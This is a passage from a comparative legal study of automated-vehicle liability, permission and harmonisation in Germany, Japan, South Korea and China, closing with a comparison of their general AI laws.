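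The German result would change slightly if the injured person were the keeper of the broken-down car. Section 17 of the Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), divides the loss between two keepers according to how far each vehicle caused it. A keeper can normally avoid this by showing that the crash was unavoidable. Section 17 rules out that defence if the cause was a fault in the vehicle or a failure of its equipment, so the keeper of the Level 3 car couldn't use it after a software failure.

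In Germany, under sections 1a and 7, the user is still the driver and the keeper is still liable even when the system is driving, so the manufacturer normally comes in only when the insurer seeks recourse. *Liability for Autonomous Vehicle Torts* (2025) instead reports that liability passes to the manufacturer when a crash happens while the system is driving, and *Comparing Tort Liability Frameworks in Autonomous Vehicle Accident Governance* repeats this. Both connect the claim with the recorder that German law requires, but the recorder only supplies evidence.

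The recorder doesn't contain much of what the insurer needs for that. *Comparing Tort Liability Frameworks* cites an estimate that an automated vehicle produces about 3,600 gigabytes of data an hour, or one gigabyte a second, while a modern ordinary car produces 25 an hour. The automated vehicle would therefore have produced about ten gigabytes in the ten seconds before the crash, including whatever its cameras and radar registered of the stationary car. The explanation for the failure is in that data, if the vehicle or the manufacturer kept it.

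A reform of German product liability law will help insurers, but not with this car. The bill had its first reading in the Bundestag on 4 March 2026 (PwC Deutschland, *Einführung der Produkthaftung für Software*, 2026), so it was further along than the Bundestag's research services recorded in May. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, gave 8 October as the date of the final vote, and a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), confirmed that week that the bill had passed. The new rules apply from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026), but not to older products such as this car, so its insurer has to rely on the old law even though the crash happens in 2027.

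### Fines and prosecution after the first crash

Running into a stationary car breaks a traffic rule in all four countries. In Germany, Japan and South Korea the user is legally the driver, but can be fined only if they were careless to some degree. The law allowed the user to read, and nothing had called for their attention, so the police would have little reason to impose a fine. These countries do not fine the manufacturer for the manoeuvre either.

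Japan's exemption for phone use applies only while the car has no defect, and a software fault may count as one. On a literal reading, the user would have lost the right to hold the phone when the system failed, without any way of knowing it. A court would probably avoid this result by asking whether the user could have noticed the fault.

China's draft would fine the manufacturer or importer for the driving, but the user might also face the small fine for causing a crash while using a phone. The police could then punish two parties for one collision.

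Whether anyone is prosecuted depends more on the details of ordinary criminal law than on the rules for automated driving. South Korea generally spares a fully insured driver from prosecution for injuring someone, unless the injury is very serious or the driver committed one of a list of grave violations. That rule protects only drivers, not an engineer whose negligence caused the software fault. In China, the offence of causing a traffic accident normally requires a death or several serious injuries, so a prosecutor probably wouldn't pursue this crash, whoever was driving.

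### If the system asks four seconds before impact

Now suppose the facts are the same except that, four seconds before the car hits the stationary one, the system asks the user to take over. The user looks up from the phone but doesn't touch the controls in time.

At 60 km/h the car covers 67 metres in four seconds. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 20 metres to stop, so the user has 2.8 seconds to put the phone down, understand the situation and start braking. This time falls to 2.1 seconds at 95 km/h and 1.4 seconds at 130 km/h. In general it is 4 − v / 14 seconds, where v is the speed in metres per second. An attentive driver could react in that time, but someone who was reading may well not.

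This doesn't affect the passenger's claim in any of the four countries, but it does affect the user's position. In Germany, section 1b requires the user to take over without delay, which German lawyers understand as without culpable hesitation. Section 1a requires the system to make its request with sufficient time to spare. Neither section sets a number of seconds. Because the law presumes that a driver was at fault, the user would have to show that four seconds were too short, and the recorded time of the request would be the best evidence.

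Japanese law focuses on whether the user is ready to take over. Park (2023), in *A Study for Improving Driving Safety Assurance for Fully Autonomous Vehicles*, describes this readiness as being able to notice a change immediately and operate the car reliably. A user who needed five seconds to take over might therefore have already broken the law by reading too intently before the request came. But the Japanese safety standard also requires the system to keep driving safely until the user takes over. South Korea requires the driver to respond without delay, and its Level 3 standard requires the car to begin a safe stop if the driver hasn't responded within ten seconds.

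The ten-second periods in the Korean standard and in UN Regulation No. 157 support the user's case. Both allow for the possibility that a person may need that long, and the collision happened after four seconds. These technical rules don't decide a claim for damages, but a court would have good reason to use them when judging how much time is sufficient.

Under China's draft, the manufacturer is responsible for the violation because the user never touched the controls and the system was therefore still on at impact. This result is clear, but the rule behind it is questionable. Gripping the wheel in the last second would have made the user the driver, so a user who tried to prevent the crash would be worse off than one who froze. The other three countries avoid this sudden switch because they treat the user as the driver throughout. However, the user can then also be blamed for what happens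 during the automated part of the journey, which the Chinese draft largely prevents.

The request also matters for the insurer's recourse against the manufacturer. The manufacturer will point to it as proof that the user had a warning. The insurer can answer that the system must have detected something four seconds before impact and could have acted on it. If the system had recognised the stationary car at that point and braked at 6 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.35 seconds, it would have stopped with more than 35 metres to spare. The manufacturer would have to explain why the system only sounded an alarm. None of the four laws settles how a late request divides the loss between user and manufacturer. In South Korea the investigation committee could give an opinion on the cause, but the courts would decide how to divide the loss.

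### A driverless shuttle hits a cyclist

A driverless shuttle with a top speed of 20 km/h carries passengers for a town's bus company, which is its keeper and service operator. The shuttle turns right across a cycle path, fails to recognise a cyclist who has right of way, and knocks her down. It sends no alert before the impact. In the control room, one remote supervisor is responsible for three shuttles and is helping another of them past a parked van. The supervisor notices the crash a minute later and calls an ambulance.

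The cyclist is left with a severe permanent disability, and her loss is 500,000 euros. One company built the shuttle and another wrote its driving software. The bus company received the shuttle in January 2027. In the Chinese version of the case, the shuttle belongs to the national pilot programme.

| | Germany | Japan | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays first | Bus company's insurer (statute) | Bus company's compulsory insurer (statute) | Bus company's compulsory insurer (statute) | Bus company's compulsory insurer (statute) |
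| Compulsory insurer's share | All 500,000 euros (statute) | At most 41.2 of 85 million yen, 48% (statute) | At most 180 of 850 million won, 21% (statute) | 198,000 of 4 million yuan, 5% (statute) |
| Who owes the rest | Nothing left | Bus company (statute) | Bus company (statute) | Bus company, with at least 5 million yuan of extra insurance (statute) |
| Recourse | Manufacturer and software company (statute) | Manufacturer; software company only if negligent (statute) | Manufacturer; software company if software is a product (inferred) | Manufacturer, software company or others at fault (statute) |
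| Recorded data | Thirteen kinds, available from the keeper (statute) | Device record (statute); independent investigation (pending) | Recorder, but no rule on what the insurer may demand (inferred) | Court can order disclosure (statute); police can retrieve data (pending) |
| Traffic fine | Probably nobody (inferred); permits at risk (statute) | Probably nobody (inferred); permit at risk (statute) | Probably nobody (inferred) | Manufacturer or importer (pending) |
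| Prosecution | Supervisor, staff or engineers, if negligent (inferred) | The same (inferred); supervisor also for neglecting duties after the crash (statute) | Supervisor, staff or engineers, if negligent (inferred) | The same, if the injury meets the threshold (inferred) |

Section 8 exempts vehicles that can't exceed 20 km/h from the keeper's strict liability. This exemption would once have covered the shuttle and denied a German cyclist her best claim, but it no longer applies to driverless vehicles while they are driving autonomously. If an employee had been steering the shuttle back to the depot by hand, the cyclist would have had to prove that somebody was careless.

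In Japan and South Korea, the older compensation acts require the bus company to pay because it is the shuttle's keeper. *Liability for Autonomous Vehicle Torts* reaches the same result by relying on the Level 4 statutes, but those impose duties of supervision and safety on the operator, not a duty to compensate. This matters if the operator's permit has expired, because the company is still the keeper and still has to pay.

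Outside the national pilot, who is responsible in China depends on the city. The same article sorts local rules into three patterns. Shenzhen, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Wuhan have separate liability rules for human and automated driving. Hefei and Hangzhou hold the safety officer responsible or, if there is none on board, the vehicle's owner or manager. Beijing, Suzhou and Wuxi leave the question to the traffic authorities under existing law. Suzhou's rules list passengers among the people who may be responsible, although a passenger in this shuttle couldn't have prevented the crash.

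### Did the supervisor do anything wrong?

The supervisor was looking at another vehicle when the shuttle hit the cyclist. This is probably not a breach of duty in Germany, because the shuttle must be able to drive without constant monitoring, and it hadn't signalled a problem or the need for a decision. If three vehicles were too many for one person to supervise, the complaint would be against the bus company, which must ensure that the supervisor's tasks get done.

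During the 2021 reform, some participants proposed that German law should presume the supervisor to be at fault, as it does with a driver. Park reports that the government refused because supervisors create much less danger than drivers. They become involved only at the vehicle's request, and then choose between approving a manoeuvre and switching the system off. Park therefore expects claims against supervisors to be difficult, but the cyclist has little need for such a claim because the keeper's insurer owes her the whole sum.

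The minute's delay matters more in Japan, where the supervisor's duties after a crash carry criminal penalties. If someone has been hurt, a supervisor who breaches them risks up to five years in prison or a fine of up to 500,000 yen, according to Park. Staff who neglect their duties at the scene risk up to one year in prison or a fine of up to 100,000 yen. This supervisor called as soon as the crash was discovered, so a conviction seems unlikely. A German supervisor must also act without delay once the shuttle has stopped, and a delay that made the cyclist's injuries worse could support a claim.

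Because the shuttle has no driver, three of the four countries have nobody to fine for failing to give way, but they can act against the service. In Japan the public safety commission can order the operator to make improvements, or it can revoke the operator's permit. In Germany the authorities can withdraw the model's operating permit or the approval of the operating area. Under section 1e an objection or lawsuit doesn't suspend the withdrawal, so the bus company would have to stop the shuttles while it argued its case. Stopping the service costs far more than a fine, but it is too drastic for a single failure to give way, so an authority may do nothing.

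Park describes two foreign models that fill this gap. The American Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act, a model law for the states, requires a company to vouch for each automated vehicle before registration and treats that company as the driver. An Australian proposal treats the system as the driver and makes a company responsible for it, much as a guardian would be. China's draft comes closest to these models because it makes a company accept the fine, but that company is automatically the manufacturer or importer, whereas a software company could volunteer under the American model.

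### Do the four laws treat victims alike?

The tables show differences in who bears the cost in the end, but the four countries treat victims largely alike at the first step of a claim. In all eight cases, the victim can turn to an insurer without proving a software defect. The Bundestag's research services (Wissenschaftliche Dienste) even describe protection in Germany as free of gaps.

The payment limits weaken the conclusion considerably. Suppose the owner in the first crash has only compulsory insurance and no savings. The German insurer still pays the passenger 100,000 euros, but the Japanese insurer pays her about 7,100 euros, the South Korean one at most 17,600 and the Chinese one about 24,800. To get the rest, she would have to sue the manufacturer and prove the defect herself, which keeper liability is supposed to spare her.

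This case is unusual because most Japanese and Korean owners buy extra insurance, but that protection comes from the owner's decision and not from the law. The conclusion holds better for the cyclist because a licensed bus company is easier to find and more likely to have proper insurance. The Chinese pilot programme's extra insurance is also large enough to cover her loss of 4 million yuan.

In a very large crash, a German victim can be worse off than a Japanese or South Korean one. Suppose the shuttle's software fails at a busy crossing and the shuttle injures twelve cyclists, who lose 1.5 million euros each, or 18 million in total. Section 12 caps the keeper's strict liability at 10 million for the whole event and reduces every claim in proportion, so each cyclist receives about 833,000 euros unless she can prove negligence or a product defect. Japan and South Korea limit what the compulsory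 insurer pays each victim, but they don't cap the keeper's total liability. A Japanese operator with enough money would have to pay all twelve cyclists in full.

The outcomes would change if the cyclist had ridden through a red light and the shuttle could not have avoided her. A Japanese or South Korean keeper might then be able to prove all three things that excuse it from liability. A German court would reduce her claim, possibly to nothing. In China she would still receive up to 10 per cent of her loss beyond the compulsory insurance, or just under 400,000 yuan. China may therefore treat a careless cyclist more generously than the other three countries do, although its rule is the least generous to someone in another car.

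Property damage is another exception, because Japan's near-strict liability doesn't cover it.

The other half of the conclusion, that the final payer differs, is also doubtful. All four countries let the insurer or keeper pass the cost of a defect to the manufacturer, but the cost stays where it first fell unless somebody can prove the defect, and all four make that hard. *Liability for Autonomous Vehicle Torts* objects that holding owners and managers mainly liable separates responsibility from control, since they can't change the software. The objection is fair for the final cost but weaker for the first payment, because the victim knows who the keeper is and the keeper has insurance.

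The two crashes, both in March 2027, could end differently for German insurers because the shuttle reached the market after 9 December 2026 and the car reached it before then. The shuttle's insurer can therefore use the new product liability rules. The car's insurer will probably have to bear the 100,000 euros itself and recover the money through premiums.

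## Where the four systems converged, where they diverged, and why

In the scores below, a layer gets 3 if all four countries treat the same case in the same way, 2 if three do, 1 if two do, and 0 if no two do or the rules don't exist yet. The scores cover rules that a government has adopted or scheduled, such as Japan's plan to apply UN Regulation No. 185 from January 2027, but not bills still in parliament, such as China's draft traffic law.

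| Layer | Test question | 2017 | 2022 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Do the rules separate automated driving from driver assistance at the same point? | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Technical safety requirements | Would evidence that satisfies one country largely satisfy the others? | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Permission procedure | Would the same vehicle go through similar authorities in a similar order? | 0 | 1 | 1 |
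| Responsibility with insurance | Can an injured person claim from the keeper's side without proving fault? | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In 2017 only Germany had a statute on when a driver could look away from the road. South Korea had defined an autonomous vehicle in 2015, but only as one that can drive without human operation. By the end of 2022 Japan and South Korea had changed their traffic laws to cover Level 3. China had a recommended standard, GB/T 40429-2021, with levels that broadly match SAE's, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. China later drew the same line between Levels 2 and 3 as the others, when its national pilot and its mandatory standard covered Levels 3 and 4 and left out Level 2. South Korea's rules fit Level 3 only loosely, because its definition of a partly autonomous vehicle also mentions continuous monitoring by the driver. The countries also differ on who the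 driver is once the system is on. It is still the user in Germany, Japan and South Korea, but probably not in China.

No country had technical requirements for automated driving in 2017. By 2022 Germany and Japan shared UN Regulation No. 157, while South Korea had a similar Level 3 standard of its own and China had no national standard. The late 2026 score counts Germany, Japan and China. SESEC's *China Unveils Mandatory ADS Safety Standards, Aligning with UN Global Tech Regulation* (2026), a briefing for European companies, notes that the Chinese standard refers to the new global technical regulation and to Regulation No. 157. South Korea had planned to adopt the UN rules by the end of 2026, which would bring the score to 3. The score measures requirements that governments have agreed to but that are not yet in force, so no manufacturer has had to meet them.

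The permission score has not changed since 2022. In 2017 Germany had legalised Level 3 but had no rules for approving a system, and South Korea had only test permits. By 2022 Germany and Japan had both decided that a national authority would approve the vehicle and a regional one would decide where it could run, and they are still the closest pair.

Responsibility was already the most similar layer in 2017, because Germany, Japan and South Korea all had keeper liability before anyone legislated for automated driving. China still ties compensation to fault, so it differs from the other three. The result would change if the comparison were about who gets the traffic fine. The score would then have been 3 in 2017, when all four countries fined the driver, and would fall to 2 once China's bill passes.

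### Who gives permission

| | Germany | Japan | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves a Level 4 model | Federal motor authority (KBA) | Transport ministry | National government | Industry ministry, within the national pilot |
| Decides where it may run | Authority named by each state; federal company for motorways | Prefectural public safety commission | Transport minister; also mayors and governors under a 2026 amendment | Ministries for the pilot, cities for tests and demonstration |
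| Role of the municipality | Authority decides in consultation with it | Mayor gives an opinion | Mayor can designate a zone | City writes its own rules |
| Decisions before a paid driverless service | 4 | 4 | At least 4 | At least 4 |
| New Level 3 car for a private buyer | Legal, but apparently none on offer | Legal, but apparently none on offer | Legal, but apparently none on offer | Not allowed |

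Which decisions a company has to repeat matters more than how many each country requires, since that number is almost the same everywhere. Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis in five cities in each country, and each city requires one local decision. The company needs 4 model approvals and 20 local decisions. If Germany, Japan and South Korea all accepted one approval under Regulation No. 185, the total would fall only from 24 to 22. This count understates the gain, since a model approval requires far more evidence than a local permit. But a UN approval doesn't remove the local decision that each new city adds.

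Private buyers can't get a new Level 3 car in any of the four countries, but for different reasons. In China the rules prevent it. The approved Changan and BAIC models went to companies in the pilot, which can't yet sell them to consumers, according to 环球网 (2025). Members of the public can only book a ride. In January 2026 环球网's motoring section reported 46 Changan cars on the road in Chongqing and 30 BAIC cars in Beijing. An industry ministry official announced in October that a second round of approvals was under way, 徐 (2026) reported in *工信部装备工业一司郭守刚：L3级自动驾驶产品第二批准入试点工作正在进行*.

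In the other three countries, the law allows sales but manufacturers have stayed away. Companies outside Germany have retreated too. Stellantis, which owns Fiat, Peugeot and Jeep, announced in February 2025 that its Level 3 system was ready, then shelved it, according to 快科技's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026). The report blames cost, narrow operating conditions, and the legal risk that a manufacturer takes on when its system does the driving.

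### Four explanations

**Membership of the UN agreements.** A government's own interest in using the UN text seems to matter more than its treaty duties. Japan, like Germany and South Korea, is a party to the 1958 Agreement, and it plans to treat a UN approval as its own from the day the Regulation takes effect, as its membership would suggest. But China has drawn on Regulation No. 157 although no treaty requires it to. It belongs only to the 1998 Agreement, which gives it a reason to use the global technical regulation. The United States co-chaired the drafting of the global regulation and voted for it, but is still consulting on voluntary guidance.

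Germany has less choice than the other three because EU governments vote as a bloc. The Council of the EU decides the bloc's position on the proposals before each WP.29 meeting.

Based on their approval traditions, we would expect countries with type approval to check automated vehicles before sale and countries with self-certification to check them afterwards. Germany fits this pattern, because its Level 4 operating permit extends the way the KBA already worked. South Korea is the obvious exception, because it lets manufacturers certify ordinary and Level 3 cars themselves but requires government certification for Level 4.

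The UN forum wrote its two texts to work under both certification traditions. The representative of OICA, the manufacturers' association, praised them for bridging different certification systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. Australia belongs to the 1958 Agreement but issues no type approvals, so a country's treaty membership doesn't always match its certification tradition.

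Manufacturers in the United States certify their own cars, yet driverless services there still depend mainly on permission from states and cities, according to MarkLines' *Global Trends in Autonomous Driving Regulations (2026)*. A country's approval tradition may therefore explain how it checks the vehicle but not how it decides where the vehicle may run.

**Inherited liability law.** Germany's keeper liability dates from 1909. Japan took the idea from German law for its compensation act of 1955, and South Korea modelled its act of 1963 on the Japanese one, so Japanese and Korean keepers must prove the same three things to escape liability to a pedestrian. All three countries kept their rules when automated driving arrived. Shortly before the Honda Legend went on the road, Freshfields' *Autonomous driving in Japan* (November 2020) found no sign that the Japanese government planned to overhaul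 its liability law.

Japan fits this explanation best, because it changed almost nothing. South Korea fits less well. It started from nearly the same act as Japan, but in 2020 it added an express recourse claim to the statute and set up an investigation committee, while Japan relied on voluntary cooperation. Inherited law therefore explains who pays the victim, but not how each country handles recourse and investigation afterwards.

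The United Kingdom reaches a similar result for victims without a tradition of keeper liability. English law has no general keeper liability, and a victim normally has to show that a driver was careless. But a 2018 act makes the insurer pay first when an approved vehicle was driving itself, and lets it recover the money from whoever was responsible. Chatzipanagiotis and Leloudas contrast this focus on insurance with the German focus on the keeper and the driver in *Automated Vehicles and Third-Party Liability*.

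*Comparing Tort Liability Frameworks in Autonomous Vehicle Accident Governance* describes a second British act, from 2024, which moves penalties for how the vehicle drives from the user to an authorised company. The United Kingdom is therefore closer to China's draft than to Germany on fines, although it shares neither China's legal tradition nor its political system.

**Industrial policy.** Governments that want their own companies to lead may allow those companies' automated cars on the road early. China fits this pattern. TechInsights (2026) calls it the only major market that tests Level 3 as a policy tool, and describes the trials as preparation for Level 4. Both models China has approved come from state-owned groups.

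Pütz, Murphy and colleagues noted in *Reasonable, Adequate and Efficient Allocation of Liability Costs for Automated Vehicles* that Germany had amended its law while other legislatures were still discussing theirs. But Germany probably wasn't mainly seeking a quick lead for its carmakers, because the 2017 amendment tied Level 3 to international rules that didn't exist yet. Mercedes got its approval more than four years later. Germany did help to lead the drafting of Regulation No. 157, so it may have been aiming at a larger market than its own. In that case, the amendment was still industrial policy, but a slow form of it.

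South Korea is a clearer exception. It put trade relations with Washington first and accepted American-built Teslas with a driving system that its rules don't allow in cars Hyundai builds in Korea.

None of the four causes explains the permission layer well. A simpler explanation is that the authorities that already controlled the roads kept the power to decide who uses them. German states run most of the road administration and now approve operating areas. Japanese public safety commissions oversee the police and now grant Level 4 permits. In Chinese cities, the traffic police and the transport office sit on the bodies that approve tests. South Korea has fit this pattern only since August 2026. For six years before that, the transport minister alone designated the pilot zones. If this explanation is right, the permission layer will change slowly, because a common rule would have to take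 power from an office that has a stake in keeping it.

### Signs of copying

The best evidence that one country studied another comes from South Korea. Park examined Germany's 2021 amendment and Japan's 2022 amendment to draw lessons for a Korean Level 4 law. Park recommends settling whether a remote supervisor must be a natural person, what training and health the role requires, and whether the supervisor should be liable for damages. Park also singles out Germany's decision to include the supervisor in compulsory insurance as a useful model. Kim, Ki and Youn made much the same proposal in 2024.

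Park also explains why copying another country's rules can go wrong. According to Park, Germany created a human supervisor partly to satisfy the 1968 road traffic convention. That reason has mattered less for Germany since the convention's Article 34 bis took effect. South Korea never ratified the 1968 convention, although the 1949 convention binds it to a similar rule. A country that copies the supervisor today should therefore do so mainly because the role is useful.

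It is harder to show that lawmakers also copied from other countries. The Korean chapter of March 2024 divides the applications between manufacturer and operator, much as German law had done three years earlier. But any country that separates the safety of a vehicle from the running of a service could arrive at this division by itself, so the resemblance is weak evidence of copying.

The same caution applies to definitions. Park finds that Japan's "automated driving device" of 2019 resembles the "autonomous driving system" in the Korean act of 2020. Both terms describe equipment that perceives the surroundings and makes decisions in place of a person. Engineers in both countries had read SAE's document, which uses the same idea, so a common source explains the similarity at least as well as copying does.

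### What it costs to cross a border

Mercedes won German approval for Drive Pilot in 2021, but it had to get separate permission before it could offer the system in Nevada and California in 2023, because the United States recognises no UN approvals. It sold the function there as a subscription for 2,500 dollars a year, while German buyers paid once, according to 凤凰网.

China is the more interesting case because its standard is so close to the UN text. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* lists China's additions as finer distinctions between Level 3 and Level 4, stronger duties to inform users, and test scenarios based on Chinese traffic. It advises European companies to look for the differences and estimate what adapting will cost. For example, if a manufacturer had tested a German system against cars cutting in on the Autobahn, it would have to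 show that the system also copes with the Chinese scenarios before selling it in China. That would probably require new simulations and track tests, and the company might have to change the software. Its German test results would help only where the scenarios match.

China's transition rule is harder on newcomers. The June 2026 draft required new models to comply from July 2027 but gave models that already had approval until August 2028. By October 2026 only Changan and BAIC had approved models. If the final rules keep the difference and no foreign company gets approval before July 2027, only Chinese manufacturers will get the extra time. Such rules are common for new vehicle standards, and this one may not be intended to protect Chinese companies, but it would have that effect.

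Germany also requires supervisors to have a technical qualification, while the draft Japanese rules that Park describes had no such requirement. The draft mainly excluded people who had lost their sight in both eyes or their hearing in both ears, and people who couldn't use the monitoring equipment or carry out the duties. A company therefore could not assume that its Japanese control room staff would qualify to supervise a German service.

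In November 2026 the KBA approved Mercedes' new Level 2 driver-assistance system under UN Regulation No. 171, and the company expects that the approval could open other markets that apply the Regulation (Ashby, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz wins German approval for point-to-point assisted driving*). A private Level 2 car needs no approved operating area, so a shared technical rule removes most of the barrier to entering other markets. Yet the system went on sale in China before it reached Europe, and Mercedes plans the German launch for the first half of 2027. The harmonised rule made one approval valid in many countries, but German customers had to wait until it was ready.

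Nobody seems to have published figures for these costs, so it is unclear whether re-testing for China costs a manufacturer a few per cent of its development budget or a large part of it. The industry's own complaint is more about operation than about the vehicles themselves. In March 2026, OICA's representative welcomed the new drafts but stressed that countries still needed to harmonise the rules on using automated vehicles.

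### Late harmonisation or national access

One reading is that the four countries first wrote different rules, each when it had to and with the legal tools it had, and that national rules are now moving towards a common text from the UN forum. The dates give this some support. Germany, Japan and South Korea all wrote Level 3 rules before Regulation No. 157 took effect, and Germany wrote Level 4 rules five years before Regulation No. 185.

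The common rules came late, but WP.29 started its programme in 2015, before any of the four countries had a Level 3 statute. The countries were therefore negotiating a common text while writing their own laws. National officials knew that common rules were coming, and some were drafting them.

A competing interpretation is that only the technical requirements converged, while each country kept control of access to its own market. On this view, the UN rules set what a system must be able to do, but each country still decides where it may operate, who may charge for it and who pays for a crash.

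Under both readings, Japan will accept UN approvals in 2027 and South Korea will write the UN requirements into its law, so those events won't show which is right. The difference should appear afterwards. If harmonisation is simply late, the time between a model's first approval and its first paid trip in another country should shrink as authorities learn to rely on each other's work. Local permits should become shorter and more alike, and China's additional test scenarios should either be added to the UN text or be dropped. If access stays national, the wait should remain about the same, with companies still filing a new application in each city.

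A good test of late harmonisation would be an operator applying to carry passengers in a Japanese city in a driverless van with a German approval under Regulation No. 185. The public safety commission has to ask the transport ministry whether the vehicle can operate without a driver, and the German approval would already settle that. The commission would still have to decide whether the operator is competent, whether the service obstructs traffic and whether it benefits residents. If the commission decided within a few weeks, late harmonisation would look right, but if it asked for a year of trials on local streets, the approval would have saved little.

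The record up to late 2026 fits national access better. The technical score has risen since 2022, while the permission score has not changed. The EU gives another reason to expect this to continue. It has a common legislature, a common court and its own type approval for Level 4, yet national law still decides when the system counts as being in control, who, if anyone, must monitor it, and what evidence is needed (Dao 2026). Germany still requires approval of the specific streets where a vehicle will drive, even if the vehicle has EU approval. A UN forum with much weaker powers is unlikely to go further than the EU has.

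The evidence is limited. Regulation No. 185 is not in force, so late harmonisation has not yet been properly tested, and companies have hardly used most of the permission procedures, least of all in Germany. Authorities often ask for too much at first and drop requirements as they gain experience. South Korea, for example, has already agreed to let Level 4 vehicles leave their zones to charge.

Regulation No. 157 is the only case where a common text has been in force for several years, and it doesn't clearly support either reading. Local permits didn't block private Level 3 cars that met the shared rule, but the few manufacturers that offered them withdrew them, largely because of their cost and limited use.

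## What the record suggests for common rules on general AI

General AI means models that can do many jobs, such as writing software, answering medical questions or looking for weaknesses in a computer network, whereas a driving system does only one. Since 2023, Japan, South Korea and China have written rules for general AI, and Germany has come under EU rules. To judge whether a UN text on cars is a useful guide to a common text on AI, it helps to know whether each country treats the two technologies alike.

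### General AI law in the same four jurisdictions

| | EU, including Germany | Japan | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | AI Act of 2024, amended in 2026 | Promotion act of 2025 | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Ministry rules on generative AI and labelling |
| What triggers safety duties for the largest models | Training above 10^25 operations | Nothing | Training above 10^26 operations, plus ministry criteria | No size trigger; duties attach to services for the public |
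| Official step before release | Notice to the Commission for the largest models | None | None | Security assessment and filing for services that can sway public opinion |
| Strongest sanction for model developers | 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher | None | 30 million won, after an ignored order | Suspension of the service |
| Driverless vehicles | Vehicle law, which must take the AI Act into account | Vehicle law | Vehicle law, and possibly the AI Act too | Vehicle law |

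The operations in the table are the arithmetic steps used to train a model, and their number is a rough measure of its size and ability. Developers of models above the EU threshold must test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers and report serious incidents. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. The European Commission's AI Office could enforce them from August 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

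The AI Act also has a tier of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or keeps a regulated product safe. Their providers must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for systems built into products, largely because the technical standards weren't ready.

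Vehicles appear in Section B of the Act's first annex, alongside trains and marine equipment (Springlex, *Annex I List of union harmonisation legislation*). The Act's high-risk duties don't apply directly to products in Section B, but the Commission must take them into account when it writes vehicle approval rules (European Commission, *Article 109*, with a matching clause in *Article 107*). In March 2025 the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) expected the Act and later car-specific rules to transform oversight of the industry, but so far little has changed for carmakers beyond this instruction to the Commission. The instruction could still matter. For example, the next revision of the EU's Level 4 approval rules will have to address human oversight, including what that means when one person watches three shuttles.

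The 2026 amendment also lets member states permit road tests of such systems, under frameworks that each state writes alone or with others, so access to the road stays national here too. The amendment moved machinery into Section B as well. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* points out that the protection remains, because the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. The EU is therefore starting to treat other machines as it treats cars.

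*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) describes the three sets of duties in South Korea's AI Basic Act, which cover high-impact AI, the most powerful models and generative AI. The title's "first" refers to safety duties for frontier models, and is correct only if the EU isn't counted as a country. Under the draft decree, summarised by Chambers, a model qualifies as one of the most powerful only if it reaches 10^26 operations and meets criteria that the science minister publishes. In January 2026 the government thought no model anywhere qualified. It also promised at least a year without investigations or sanctions.

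In South Korea, high-impact AI covers ten areas, including transport, and Bizhankook gives vehicles at Level 4 or above as an example. Operators of high-impact AI must have a plan for explaining the system's decisions, according to a Future of Privacy Forum comparison (2025). A shuttle operator could therefore have to explain why an end-to-end driving model turned when it did, which engineers find hard to do.

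The first changes to the Korean act promoted AI adoption. From 21 July 2026, public bodies had to give AI products priority consideration, while industry was still asking how to tell which systems are high-impact (이데일리, *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는*, 2026). The draft decree widened eligibility for support to include job seekers and farmers (Shin & Kim, *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고*, 2026). In August the government published national ethics principles, with three core values and seven guidelines. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* that experts consider them closer to a declaration than to rules.

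Japan's act is lighter still. The contents list in Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (2025) has chapters on principles, policies, a national plan and a strategic headquarters, but none on penalties. White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law* also notes that the act carries no fines. The guidelines that followed in December 2025 are voluntary, according to Clifford Chance (2026). A table by the Future of Privacy Forum (2025) shows that the act applies mainly to domestic companies, whereas the Korean act reaches foreign companies whose AI affects Korean users.

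The Japanese cabinet approved a second national AI plan on 14 July 2026 (MLex, *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty*, 2026), seven months after the first. *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) aims to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". It also acknowledges that AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks by themselves, blur who is responsible for what they do. To address this, it combines law, controls built into the technology and better management inside organisations.

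China has no general AI statute, but interim measures have applied to generative AI services offered to the public since August 2023. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and must file their algorithms with the authorities. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video, both visibly and in the file's metadata. The 2023 measures do not cover a model that a company uses only internally, however capable it is. The national legislature planned to revise the traffic law in 2026, but on AI legislation it planned only to step up research, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions*.

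### Does the driving pattern repeat?

All four countries now separate driver assistance from automated driving at the same point, but this agreement mostly does not extend to general AI. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is subject to special safety duties in Germany but falls below South Korea's threshold. In Japan and China, its size makes no legal difference.

Approval rules for driving and AI differ even more. Japan required approval from two authorities for the slow electric carts in Eiheiji but requires none for an AI model that can attack computer networks. South Korea demands certification before anyone can sell a driverless bus but lets developers release AI models without prior approval. China is the most consistent because it checks both cars and public AI services beforehand, though its AI checks focus more on content than on dangerous abilities. All four countries are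 stricter with vehicles, which can run people over, so a country's regulatory habits explain little by themselves.

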